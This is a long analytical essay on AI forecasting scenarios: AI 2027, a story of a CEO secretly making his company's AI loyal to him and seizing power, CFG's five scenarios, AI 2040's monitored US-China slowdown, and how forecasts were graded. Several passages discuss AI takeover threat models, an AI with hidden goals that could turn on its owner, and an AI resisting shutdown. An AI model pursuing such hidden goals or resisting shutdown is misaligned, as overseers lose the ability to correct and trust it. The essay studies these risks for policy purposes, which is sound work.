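Kokotajlo found the pattern of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things often happened in the project's tabletop exercises. He conceded a flaw in the original slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. One reader doubted that four deaths in a hospital would move anyone, and guessed it would take about 10,000. Another wanted the next version to name real companies, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each behave differently if they were in the lead.

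### When the AI obeys its owner

*AI 2027* has one ending in which nobody controls the AI and another in which a committee does. Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes a third possibility, in which a chief executive controls it alone. Members of the project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were 50%, the overall chance would be 1% to 10%.

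Kastner stated four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI the goals they intend.
- Other people can't reliably check what goals an AI has.
- One company and one country are far ahead.
- The head of that company is willing to take power when he has the opportunity.

In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to push him aside, so he secretly has the company's AI systems made loyal to him. The government then creates an oversight committee, as in *AI 2027*, but the AI that advises the committee already works for him. It helps to remove his American rivals and shapes public opinion in his favour. He never needs a coup. Presidents and Congress keep their titles while he makes the decisions, and people live in peace and prosperity.

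The first two assumptions are hard to reconcile, as Kastner acknowledged. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, its developers would struggle to be sure they had given it the right ones. An AI that serves the chief executive looks the same as one that is using him and will turn on him later. He would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, and Kastner hoped this might deter someone in that position. It might not deter a person who already expected to lose everything.

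A close race like Veld's would weaken the third assumption, because rivals with equally good AI could expose the plot or resist it. In this respect, Kastner's story supports Buterin's argument against helping one company win.

One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation, such as adjusting what people see on social media, could raise the odds of success more than about tenfold. That would take a chief executive's chance of becoming dictator from, for example, one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The commenter had little confidence in the figure, but the comment raises the question a sceptic should ask, which is how much a loyal AI can do in politics. The chief executive gets such an AI in the part of the story set before 2028, and everything after that depends on the answer.

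Kastner called the story one of a few that seemed about equally likely to him. He thought a sufficiently concerned government could prevent this kind of takeover more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It could require transparency early, monitor everyone at the company, including its head, and make sure no one has private access to a powerful AI that refuses nothing.

### Five scenarios and no best guess

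Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did most of their work on *Advanced AI* between August 2024 and April 2025, before *AI 2027* came out. Their scenarios aren't a response to *AI 2027*, but their method is the clearest alternative to it. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

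The two axes are a guide for readers. CFG built the scenarios from more factors, in this order:

1. The team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions, such as the success of alignment research or a crisis over Taiwan.
2. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash because this acts through other factors, and job losses because they mostly follow from what AI can do.
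3. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI can make the whole research process at least three times as fast.
4. Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers (2^9). The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.
5. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and drafted each one year by year.
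6. Outside experts criticised the drafts in writing and in discussions, and the team revised them.

One rule discarded combinations in which the United States and China started an all-out AI race even though AI couldn't speed up research. This rule alone removed 128 of the 512 combinations. It is debatable, because governments can race to develop something that never works. A reader who disagrees with the rule can restore those combinations, whereas someone writing a single story might never notice having excluded them.

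The experts changed some of the plots. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After reviewers suggested that rival countries might settle into a long, wary standoff, the team wrote both endings. CFG counted 20 experts, excluding people who worked directly for AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20, so CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* aren't fully independent of each other.

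The yes-or-no questions lose a good deal of detail. An AI that makes research three times as fast and one that makes it 2,000 times as fast both count as "yes", although the argument between *AI 2027* and its critics is about that difference. CFG's figures for computing and research ability don't supply the missing detail, since the team derived them from the stories to make the stories easier to compare.

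CFG also gave no probabilities, because it wanted policymakers to consider every scenario. This makes the set useful for testing a policy, but readers can easily treat the scenarios as equally likely. A policy that works in four of the five looks robust, but if the fifth has a 60% chance of happening, the policy will probably fail.

The lack of probabilities also makes the set hard to score. In Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026 and AI agents still struggle with long tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 count against that story. But since CFG never gave Plateau a probability, nobody can work out how much better the other four now look, or whether CFG's judgement was good. *AI 2027* took a risk that CFG avoided, because readers could tell roughly how much more slowly events moved than in its story.

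CFG's five short scenarios cover more of the possible futures that the most likely story leaves out, and an official choosing between policies should know about these. A single long story is better for judging whether a chain of events makes sense, because each step has to follow from the last. Five short ones have less room for that, and CFG accepted this limit when it left out much of the day-to-day disruption that AI would cause.

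### A memo for investors

Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, brought the form to finance in 2026 with a memo written as if in 2028. A future history suits investors, who are used to reading explanations of why a market fell. Share prices dropped after the memo circulated.

A falling share price is weak evidence that investors believed the story. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose half its value if the memo's scenario came true, and that investors raise their estimate of that chance from 2% to 6%. Its shares should fall by about 2%, even though investors still consider the story very unlikely. Some investors may also have sold only because they expected others to, and other news that day could have moved prices.

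Investors also respond to a dated story differently from researchers, who can wait to see whether it comes true. An investor has to trade before the predicted events, so a story about 2028 can affect prices in 2026 whether or not those events ever happen.

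## AI 2040, a scenario that recommends instead of predicting

According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one strong criticism of *AI 2027* was that neither of its endings told readers what anyone should do. The team spent most of the next year on an answer, and AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They want governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, the year in the title. Without a delay, they expect companies to build it within one to ten years.

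### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project's 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method. To put a proposal under scenario scrutiny, you try to write a detailed and plausible story in which governments adopt it and the world is better off. If you can't, the proposal probably has a serious flaw, but succeeding only shows that it meets a minimum standard. The post compares this to bidding for a construction contract, where a firm has to submit a blueprint and a breakdown of costs, but submitting them doesn't mean it should get the work.

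Writing a story forces the author to keep asking what happens next. Many strategies amount to "beat China in an AGI race", and Gwern asked what the winner would then do. Suppose America gets AGI first and China declares a national emergency and catches up within a year. America could spend that year attacking Chinese computers, selling China a licence or simply enjoying the economic growth. Anyone writing this as a story has to decide which of these America does, even though the strategy doesn't specify it.

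The post also recommends asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others do. Countries that have signed a treaty against racing still have reasons to cheat, so if nobody in a story tries to, the writer has to explain why. One reader objected that this test works badly for leaders who act on ego or whim, and gave Trump's tariffs as an example. The post does allow for actors who misjudge their interests, provided the writer says why.

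The best evidence for the method is a mistake in the team's own plan that they noticed only when they wrote the story. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could code better than any person. Then they realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking what the other side was doing, and much of it didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their recommendations for the present. A good critic might have noticed the gap without a story.

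### One country chooses well

In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new government proposes joint regulation to China in 2029. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies keep training AI there under a limit on its abilities, which the two countries raise together. All AI research is public. By about 2035 the best systems match top human experts, and the limit stays there while billions of copies work on alignment. Around 2040, people are confident that the systems are aligned, so they give them the most dangerous powers of government, such as control of nuclear weapons, and allow superintelligence to be developed.

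The authors also sketch four other courses the United States could take.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a monitored slowdown with China |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | Spends its lead over China on being more careful |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Tries to shut development down |

The rule that America chooses wisely while everyone else behaves believably suits a recommendation to the American government. A chess book that recommends an opening likewise assumes that you will play it and that your opponent will reply as well as he can, since a cooperative opponent would not test the opening. Entrants in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest had been free to give everyone good intentions. Under AI 2040's rule, the hardest scene to write was China's acceptance of an enforced tie. AI 2040 argues that China shares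 America's worries about the speed of change and is also losing the race, so a tie would improve its position.

But the rule covers only choices, so it can't settle how difficult alignment is, and it only partly settles whether the agreement lasts. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the team's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. In the main story, the agreement survives from 2029 to 2040. So even if America makes the right choice, the story follows the luckier half of the possible outcomes. The team's claim to predict the plan's effects is therefore better suited to particular effects, such as how China would respond to an inspection, than to the whole decade.

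### The chips nobody can find

Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both do all they can to cheat. Most AI chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city and are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through chipmakers' sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

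AI 2040 then supposes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. In the branch where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the world's research computing. It can still read everybody else's methods, because the research is public. The plan therefore holds back improvements in methods, which the secret project could copy, and relies more on increases in computing. On these assumptions, the team calculated that the secret project would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, which gives the world about a decade to solve alignment before the project could win.

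Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the 98.5%. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Sales records identify a chip's first buyer, who may have resold it. If inspectors found every other chip in China but missed one in twenty of the smuggled ones, they would have missed about 1.7% of the total. By 2029, however, chips smuggled before 2026 will be a tiny part of the world's stock and several years old, and large numbers of them would still need a lot of electricity. *Additional research for Plan A*, the team's list of open questions, says that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain, so the decade is a rough estimate.

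A country could also try to train a frontier model by linking ordinary phones and computers together. The team estimates that this would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and nobody could do that in secret.

Two other considerations limit the delay. As chips and methods improve, a dangerous AI will eventually need only the kind of hardware a university owns, and inspectors could not find all of that. Agreements also break down. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the yearly risk of breakdown were constant, the 48% risk over ten years would mean a risk of about 6.3% a year (1 − 0.52^0.1), 28% over five years and 73% over twenty. A shorter delay would be less likely to break down but would leave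 less time for alignment.

The year 2040 is less firm than the title suggests. In the story, the intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for narrative flow. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it.

### Supplements that argue for a design

The five supplements to *AI 2027* mostly estimated facts that the plot depended on, such as when AI would be able to code. AI Futures Project lists fifteen supplements for *AI 2040*, in four groups: policies, analysis of those policies, economics and speculation. The policy supplements explain how to do things, such as checking what a data centre is computing. Engineers can test such a claim by building the equipment and trying to fool it, whereas readers of the 2025 timelines forecast mostly had to wait to see if it was right. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years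 to develop, so engineers could find out well before 2029 whether it works.

The analysis supplements include estimates that count against the plan, such as the risk that the agreement will collapse. These estimates are more useful to a critic than arguments in favour, and Friedman's objection relies on them. But the people who proposed the plan also calculated how it might fail. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), Halstead led the modelling of secret projects, and Dean led the research on verification and the modelling of computing and the economy. In 2025, forecasters from FutureSearch had at least published a separate estimate of the timelines.

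Another supplement marks which parts of the story are aspirations and which are there for realism. The team needed this because recommended and predicted events look the same in a story. Zvi reports that Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the drafts, complained that readers couldn't tell the two apart. For example, a reader could reasonably take the handover of power in 2040 as the team's ideal, although Zvi says the team would prefer a slower one.

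### Would anyone agree to it?

Friedman reports that individual authors gave Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. He argues that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". Semafor's *View* likewise described the plan as a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed.

Friedman is right that the story can't show whether America would adopt the plan. It is still worth asking whether the plan would work if adopted, just as doctors want to know whether a medicine works even if patients may forget to take it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

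A harder problem, raised by a reader of the announcement, is that the stipulation may conflict with the rest of the story. Both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, and the reader asked why the winner wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, which would be popular and have legal precedents. A government that believes superintelligence is coming would hardly leave it in private hands, and one that doesn't believe it has no reason to make a deal with China. This objection uses the team's own test, since it identifies an actor that isn't following its incentives. The team can answer that America wisely decides against a takeover, but the story becomes a weaker test the more often it relies on wisdom to override incentives it has created.

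China's incentives could also change. When a critic asked whether the plan was really a deal, an author at AI Futures Project conceded that China would have much less reason to agree if it caught up, or if it didn't realise that being a few months behind could be fatal, but added that America would then be more likely to want an agreement. This helps only if both countries want one at the same time, and a close race that each expects to win might be the worst case.

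### Is a decade enough?

Some readers thought the plan was too weak to prevent a disaster. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that controlling data centres would not save anyone if a researcher published a method so efficient that a modest computer could run a superintelligence. Plan A requires researchers to publish their work, but he wanted governments to restrict its spread, as they do with nuclear weapons research. An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to them if there were the political will.

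Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments had such a method. Each could run it in secret, so the agreement would hold only if both were too frightened of the AI to use it. The first reader replied that he still expected extinction within three years in that case and mainly wanted to buy time. They disagreed about whether there is a safe way to proceed, which better inspections can't settle.

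Nate Soares, a co-author of the book with the Sable story, called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. But he doubted that the plan would work as written, because people working on alignment with AI's help would probably reach wrong answers and carry on anyway. He thought its best prospect was to produce evidence that would persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. *AI 2040* treats Plan S sympathetically but argues that an outright shutdown would be unstable and harder to agree on. A shutdown might also make cheating more rewarding, because a hidden AI project would give a country little advantage in a world full of advanced AI and robots but could give it a large one where nobody else had any. However, if the world had dismantled its chip factories, cheaters couldn't buy replacement chips, and any robot factories they built would be conspicuous.

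People who don't expect superintelligence soon have the opposite objection, that Plan A would delay useful technology for nothing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Zvi agreed that anyone who shares this view should oppose the plan. So Plan A doesn't follow the same team's advice from a year earlier, to choose policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Greenblatt argued, though, that its verification and openness would be valuable even if governments carried out the rest badly.

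### The world it leads to

Even with the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend grows 64-fold in those two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows fourfold. Paying the 2035 amount to 340 million Americans would cost about $540 trillion, about 18 times US output in 2025. *AI 2040* adjusts these amounts for extreme falls in prices and ties the dividend to the amount of computing, so the comparison is rough, but the dividend would still have to take up a very large share of even this economy. Zvi thought the economic projections were too optimistic and that the plan didn't depend on them.

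Some people wouldn't want this world even if it were affordable. One critic of the AI Futures Project expected that attempting the plan would destroy things they personally cared about. Others saw chip tracking as the start of a surveillance state, which Alexander disputes. He also argues that people who want rapid growth should like the plan because it offers cures for cancer by 2035. He is probably right about growth, but many people care more about having a job or a say in how fast their country changes, and growth of 100% a year wouldn't clearly improve either.

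### Who is it for?

*AI 2040* is about 90 pages as a PDF, excluding supplements. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one reader said he had always struggled to understand whom such texts were for, since politicians don't know or care about ideas like acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate). *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* exists because its writer thought some people who should read the scenario never would. Zvi expected most people to know it only as a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China.

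The authors had anticipated part of this. Their 2025 post recommends giving busy policymakers a clear list of main ideas as well as a story. Alexander writes that they moved the discussion of how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried it would put off people in Washington. When Semafor asked whether a more hopeful message might persuade more people, Kokotajlo said the goal was careful analysis and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into a compelling plan.

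On this view the text needs to reach only a few careful readers who write policy for others. Alexander adds that governments change course mainly in a crisis, and then use whatever plausible plan is available. He also describes Plan A as a floor, which voters could use to judge whether any politician's proposal leads somewhere better. Neither use requires a president to read 90 pages, but both require a summary that includes the parts that make the plan work. For example, a deal with China without the inspections would be a much worse policy.

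### How the plan could fail

Even if governments never adopt the plan, AI 2040 makes claims that could turn out to be false before 2029. Engineers might find that a determined government could fool any monitoring equipment they can build. Researchers might discover a way to train a dangerous AI on a few hundred chips, so that finding 98.5% of all chips no longer helped. China might overtake the United States and lose its main reason to agree.

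A recommendation can also fail because another one is better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Plan A has a 9% chance of adoption and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, an expected reduction of 2.7 points. A modest law that would cut the risk by only 10 points, but has a 40% chance of adoption, has an expected reduction of 4 points. People can push for both, and work on Plan A may make the modest law more likely, but someone with time for only one should choose the law.

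The team seems to accept this. It has said it would like to see scenarios that vary its assumptions, and scenarios for less desirable plans that governments could adopt more easily. If one of those plans offered nearly as much safety and were much more likely to be adopted, Plan A would have failed as advice, even if all its predictions were correct.

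## Whether a detailed story informs or misleads

The *AI 2040* team found a gap in its own plan because it had to write the plan out as a story. People usually defend dated vignettes with cases like this, arguing that detail exposes gaps, makes disagreement specific, and lets people check the story later. All three claims are at least partly true, but the benefits go mainly to authors and critics. Someone who only reads the story may believe it more than the evidence justifies, an effect psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

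### What detail is good for

Lifland told AXRP that someone who speaks vaguely is more likely to be right, but that a specific hypothesis is worth having even if it is unlikely. Someone who claims that "AI will transform work" doesn't have to decide which jobs change first or who pays for the software, so a contradiction can go unnoticed for years.

But writing the details down doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the contradiction. In 2021 Kokotajlo overlooked the cost of the video-game companion in his story, even though the companion was there from the beginning. That detail could help only if somebody asked what the companion would cost.

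The second premise is that a story shows people exactly where they disagree, as Kokotajlo had hoped in 2021. *AI 2027* did provoke specific replies. One critic realised that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count unless he had published his own forecast. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), he predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. These predictions are more specific than most criticism but less specific than the story, since someone will have to decide, for example, whether the attack on Hugging Face was "particularly scary".

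Only some of a story's claims can be checked later. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the authors could grade the story's claims about test scores and revenue but not its claims about alignment, because nobody can confirm whether a model is aligned until something goes wrong. In *AI 2027*, alignment decides whether people survive, so a reader who found every revenue figure correct could still know very little about which ending to expect.

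### Ten steps at 80%

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). At 90% a step, the chance is 35%, and at 70% it is less than 3%. Few people could say whether a given step is 70% or 90% likely, so two reasonable readers who differ only slightly on each step might differ tenfold on the probability of the whole story.

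Kokotajlo accepts this, and told Collier that each layer of speculation reduces the probability. Marcus raised it as an objection in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he repeated his earlier view that there was a very small chance of things going exactly as described and a vastly higher chance that they wouldn't.

That is correct, but it is equally true of any story with as much detail, including one in which AI progress stalls. It is a good reason not to expect the exact events of *AI 2027*, but a weaker reason to dismiss the ending, which may not need all of them. If the ending needs only four of the ten steps, and each of those is 80% likely given the others before it, the chance of all four is 41% (0.8^4). The ending could also come about by other routes, as AI assistants did without any training on Diplomacy, which could raise its probability further.

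Sceptics can also make the opposite mistake by estimating each step separately. In early 2025 someone might have given each of ten steps a 50% chance and multiplied them to get 0.1%. But if the first nine steps have happened, AI has been advancing quickly, and the tenth is much more likely than it looked in 2025. The multiplication is valid only if the sceptic estimates the last step as if the first nine had already happened, which is hard to do without something like a story.

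### Experiments on plausible detail

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

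Experienced forecasters made a similar error. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at an international forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland in the same year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding an event cannot make a forecast more likely, but the second group's estimate was more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion gave them a reason for the suspension.

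A dated vignette gives a reason for nearly every event, and these reasons can mislead readers about how likely the story is. "Assistants finally work, investment soars and chips run short in 2026" is easier to believe than "chips run short in 2026", but it is less probable because it also requires the first two events to happen.

In the experiments, people made quick judgments about one-sentence events, so the results can't show how large the effect is for someone who spends an afternoon reading *AI 2027* and its footnotes. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the wording of the question matters a lot. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. A reader of a vignette can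 likewise ask in how many of 100 worlds that start like ours a given event would happen.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that the first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did, though neither had been given new information about the election.

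Carroll's result applies to authors as well as readers. When writing out a possibility leads Kokotajlo to take it seriously, he may have discovered that each step makes sense, or he may just have spent weeks imagining it, and the two might feel the same. But imagination alone wouldn't explain why writing has made other possibilities look less plausible to him, so he does seem to be learning something from writing them out.

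Philip Tetlock tested a common defence of scenarios, that considering several of them keeps people open-minded. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts estimate the chances of various futures for Canada and Japan, then work through scenarios of how each might come about. Their estimates rose for so many of the futures that the probabilities added up to more than one, even though only one of the futures could happen. The effect was stronger among "foxes", the experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, although foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of his study.

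Readers can partly correct their overconfidence in detailed stories by adding up the probabilities they give to several of them. A reader of the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations might give each a 30% chance. These add up to 150%, but if the scenarios are mutually exclusive, their probabilities can average at most 20%, and less if something outside the set might happen. Someone who reads only one story has no total to check.

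Researchers could run the equivalent experiment on AI scenarios fairly cheaply. One group would estimate the chance of an AI takeover by 2030 without reading a story, a second after reading the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, and a third after reading an equally detailed story in which progress stalls. If the two stories moved estimates by similar amounts in opposite directions, readers would probably be responding to the detail more than to the evidence.

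### How the 2021 story turned out

Scott Alexander introduced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten by recalling Kokotajlo's earlier story and writing, "He got it all right." Alexander immediately added exceptions: the early Diplomacy result, the propaganda, which mostly did not appear, and American limits on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 instead of 2024.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is more systematic. Its author, a LessWrong user, extracted 35 predictions from the story's first three years and scored each one for correctness and difficulty.

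| Year in the story | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on the previous year's. The grader thought the technical predictions did better than the social ones, and that the story underestimated AI's capabilities. He was most impressed by the predictions that revenue would repay training costs within about a year, that 2024 would bring nothing substantially bigger, and that the largest training run would use about 5×10^25 FLOP.

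He spent roughly an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was by then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, although Lifland did not check every prediction or endorse every score. Another grader might have reached a different total. For instance, Collier told Kokotajlo that some bigger models had been trained in 2024, and Kokotajlo agreed, so one of the three most impressive predictions was arguably a miss.

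The clearest misses concern factories. In the story, new plants ease the chip shortage in 2024. According to the LessWrong evaluation, seven plants opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier added that the shortage had worsened, especially for high-bandwidth memory. Kokotajlo conceded that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build factories. He rejected the broader criticism that he overestimates how fast AI spreads, saying that he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and there were already billions.

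Some of Kokotajlo's predictions about chatbots' personalities were partly right. As he predicted, companies first trained their chatbots to deny having feelings and later moved away from this, but he thought he had probably overestimated the role of market forces. Anthropic and xAI, for example, seem to have chosen their chatbots' characters for ideological reasons. He also made the very specific prediction that at least one popular LessWrong post in 2025 would be written mostly by AI, but neither he nor Collier could remember this happening.

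Overall, he thought events had been closer to the story than he expected, and that he had been rather lucky with the exact years.

### AI 2027 at 65% of its speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded *AI 2027* themselves in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the story, and the paces varied widely.

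| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount, while revenue was slightly ahead of its prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace that the team's model implied, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the team had published by mistake.

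Their overall figure of 65% depends on how they averaged. A plain average of all 15 numerical predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing, which was mostly on pace. The authors thought computing was a poor guide to how close powerful AI was, so they averaged by category instead, which gave 58–66%. They were grading their own work, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the less flattering method.

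They then adjusted the rest of the scenario's timeline. At 65% of the predicted pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation assumes the same events would happen more slowly. But the separate measures ranged from about a fifth of the predicted pace to more than the full pace, and a world in which revenue grows quickly while abilities lag might differ from the scenario in more than timing.

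By August 2026 their estimate had risen to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in what they counted, since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says they dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, including the one that had done so badly. The biggest of the other failures they acknowledged was the prediction about public interest in AI, which had not risen at all on the survey they had chosen. In the story's mid-2026, China combines its AI companies' projects and makes buying chips a priority, but the authors thought they would have heard if this had happened. They also doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic deserved the security level the story gave OpenBrain, because neither company was yet secure against its own AI agents.

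### Later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) set out Kokotajlo's and Lifland's views on AI timelines over the years. The table gives their median forecasts for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The April 2026 figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reported that both medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

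| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2021 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart. By the time *AI 2027* came out they were three years apart, and nearly all of the change was in Lifland's forecast. This suggests that Kokotajlo's early view was the better one, but Lifland attributed part of his change in 2024 to spending time with people who expected AGI soon, which isn't evidence about AI.

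In 2025 the team moved its forecasts to later dates, and the change was widely reported, often wrongly. The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the old modal year with a new median, or implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Marcus announced in November 2025 that the scenario had "officially been postponed", and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. This is probably the clearest case of the story's detail misleading people, even though the team had published its longer medians with the story.

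In April 2026 the team moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates for several reasons, including better data from METR, a faster doubling time for the time horizon and the rapid growth of coding agents. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon that AI would need to automate coding from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That last change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and it shows how much the forecasting model's dates depend on its users' impressions.

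In August they added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that full automation required a speed-up of 20 times, and that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubled every five months. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months and a date in 2029. A third method used revenue, and all three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He found this reassuring, although he had guessed the inputs to all three himself.

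The largest jump came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress nearly twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's help. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, the year in the story. The authors calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this had been one of the measures running behind.

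Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to benchmark trends accelerating as they did. Zvi thought the change was in the right direction but that people should have made much of it months earlier, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* drew nearly the opposite conclusion from other data. It found that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. METR and Naam could both be right, since METR was estimating the overall speed of one company's progress and Naam was looking at another company's everyday use of AI.

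### Why the 2021 story is the one people remember

People still read *What 2026 looks like* because it turned out to be accurate, so how strongly its success supports its method depends on how many people wrote similar stories. Suppose a detailed five-year story has a 5% chance of being this accurate by luck, and a 50% chance if writing one year at a time works. If only one person had written such a story, its success would be ten times as likely if the method works. If five people had, at least one success would be about four times as likely if the method works. If fifty had, at least one would succeed by luck 92% of the time, so knowing that at least one succeeded would be almost no evidence for the method.

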